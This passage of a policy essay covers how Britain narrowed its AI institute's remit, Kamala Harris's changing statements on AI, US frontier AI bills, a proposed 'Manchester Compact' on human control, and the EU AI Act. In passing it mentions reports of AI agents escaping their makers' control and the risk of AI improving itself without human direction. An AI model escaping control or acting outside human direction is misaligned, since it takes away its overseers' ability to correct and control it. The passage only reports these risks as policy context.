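The foundations kept working together after she left office. In October 2025 several of them, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, joined others in Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years.

### Britain's institute

Britain narrowed its institute's remit four months before the United States did the same. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine social harms such as bias as well as the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

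Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with those issues, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. Sunak's officials had also left bias to other bodies when they set the summit's agenda.

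It is disputed how much changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press its focus "from the start has been on security". If he was right, the government gave up a promise about bias that the institute had never done much to carry out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models carry serious risks of their own in national security work, partly because they are vulnerable to hacking.

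The two institutes mostly kept deliberate harms in scope and dropped those caused by an organisation's own faulty or unfair software. The older man who loses his health cover and the father in prison therefore fall outside both remits. But neither government simply chose future catastrophes over present harms. Fraud and child sexual abuse are happening now, and Kyle set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

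Loss of control is an exception, at least in Britain. Kyle wrote in the same letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. The American centre's page does not include this risk among its examples.

### What Harris has said since

During her 2024 campaign, Harris talked about AI mainly as a contest. In her speech accepting the Democratic nomination that August, she promised that the United States would lead the world on space and AI, and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". She did not repeat her argument about existential harms, but convention speeches cover most subjects in only a few words, so the omission is weak evidence about whether she still believed it.

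By October 2026, Harris wanted the United States and China to cooperate on AI, according to The Straits Times. Her warnings in Seoul that month were close to the Bletchley agenda and now included loss of control. She had new reasons to raise it, because models had become far more capable and reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control had alarmed the public. She had also left office and no longer had to defend an administration's programme.

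Her emphasis in Seoul was nearly the reverse of what it had been in London, but that doesn't mean she abandoned the London definition. Loss of control belongs on a "full spectrum" as much as biased software does, and adding it fills the largest gap in her original list.

### Proposals at the end of 2026

The main proposals in Congress treat frontier AI as a separate subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

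The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the two kinds of risk together, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Someone hurt by an AI agent might then have a claim under the same law that would let officials limit how fast models improve. A man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search probably would not have a claim, since police don't need a frontier model to compare photographs. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

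Britain's latest proposal also starts from loss of control. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's release, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

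Those headings could apply to a benefits office as easily as to an AI laboratory. Human oversight matters when software decides who gets care, and an incident report could describe a wrongful arrest. Governments have yet to negotiate the text that will determine whether the compact covers such cases. Burnham argues for the compact by citing the danger that AI might begin to improve itself without human direction.

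The European Union covers both kinds of risk in one law, the AI Act. It places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and separate duties on "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring, policing and health insurance. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In July 2026 an amendment postponed those on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment added the ban on apps that make fake nudes, which addresses one of Harris's examples, but it delayed the rules most relevant to the older man and the young father.
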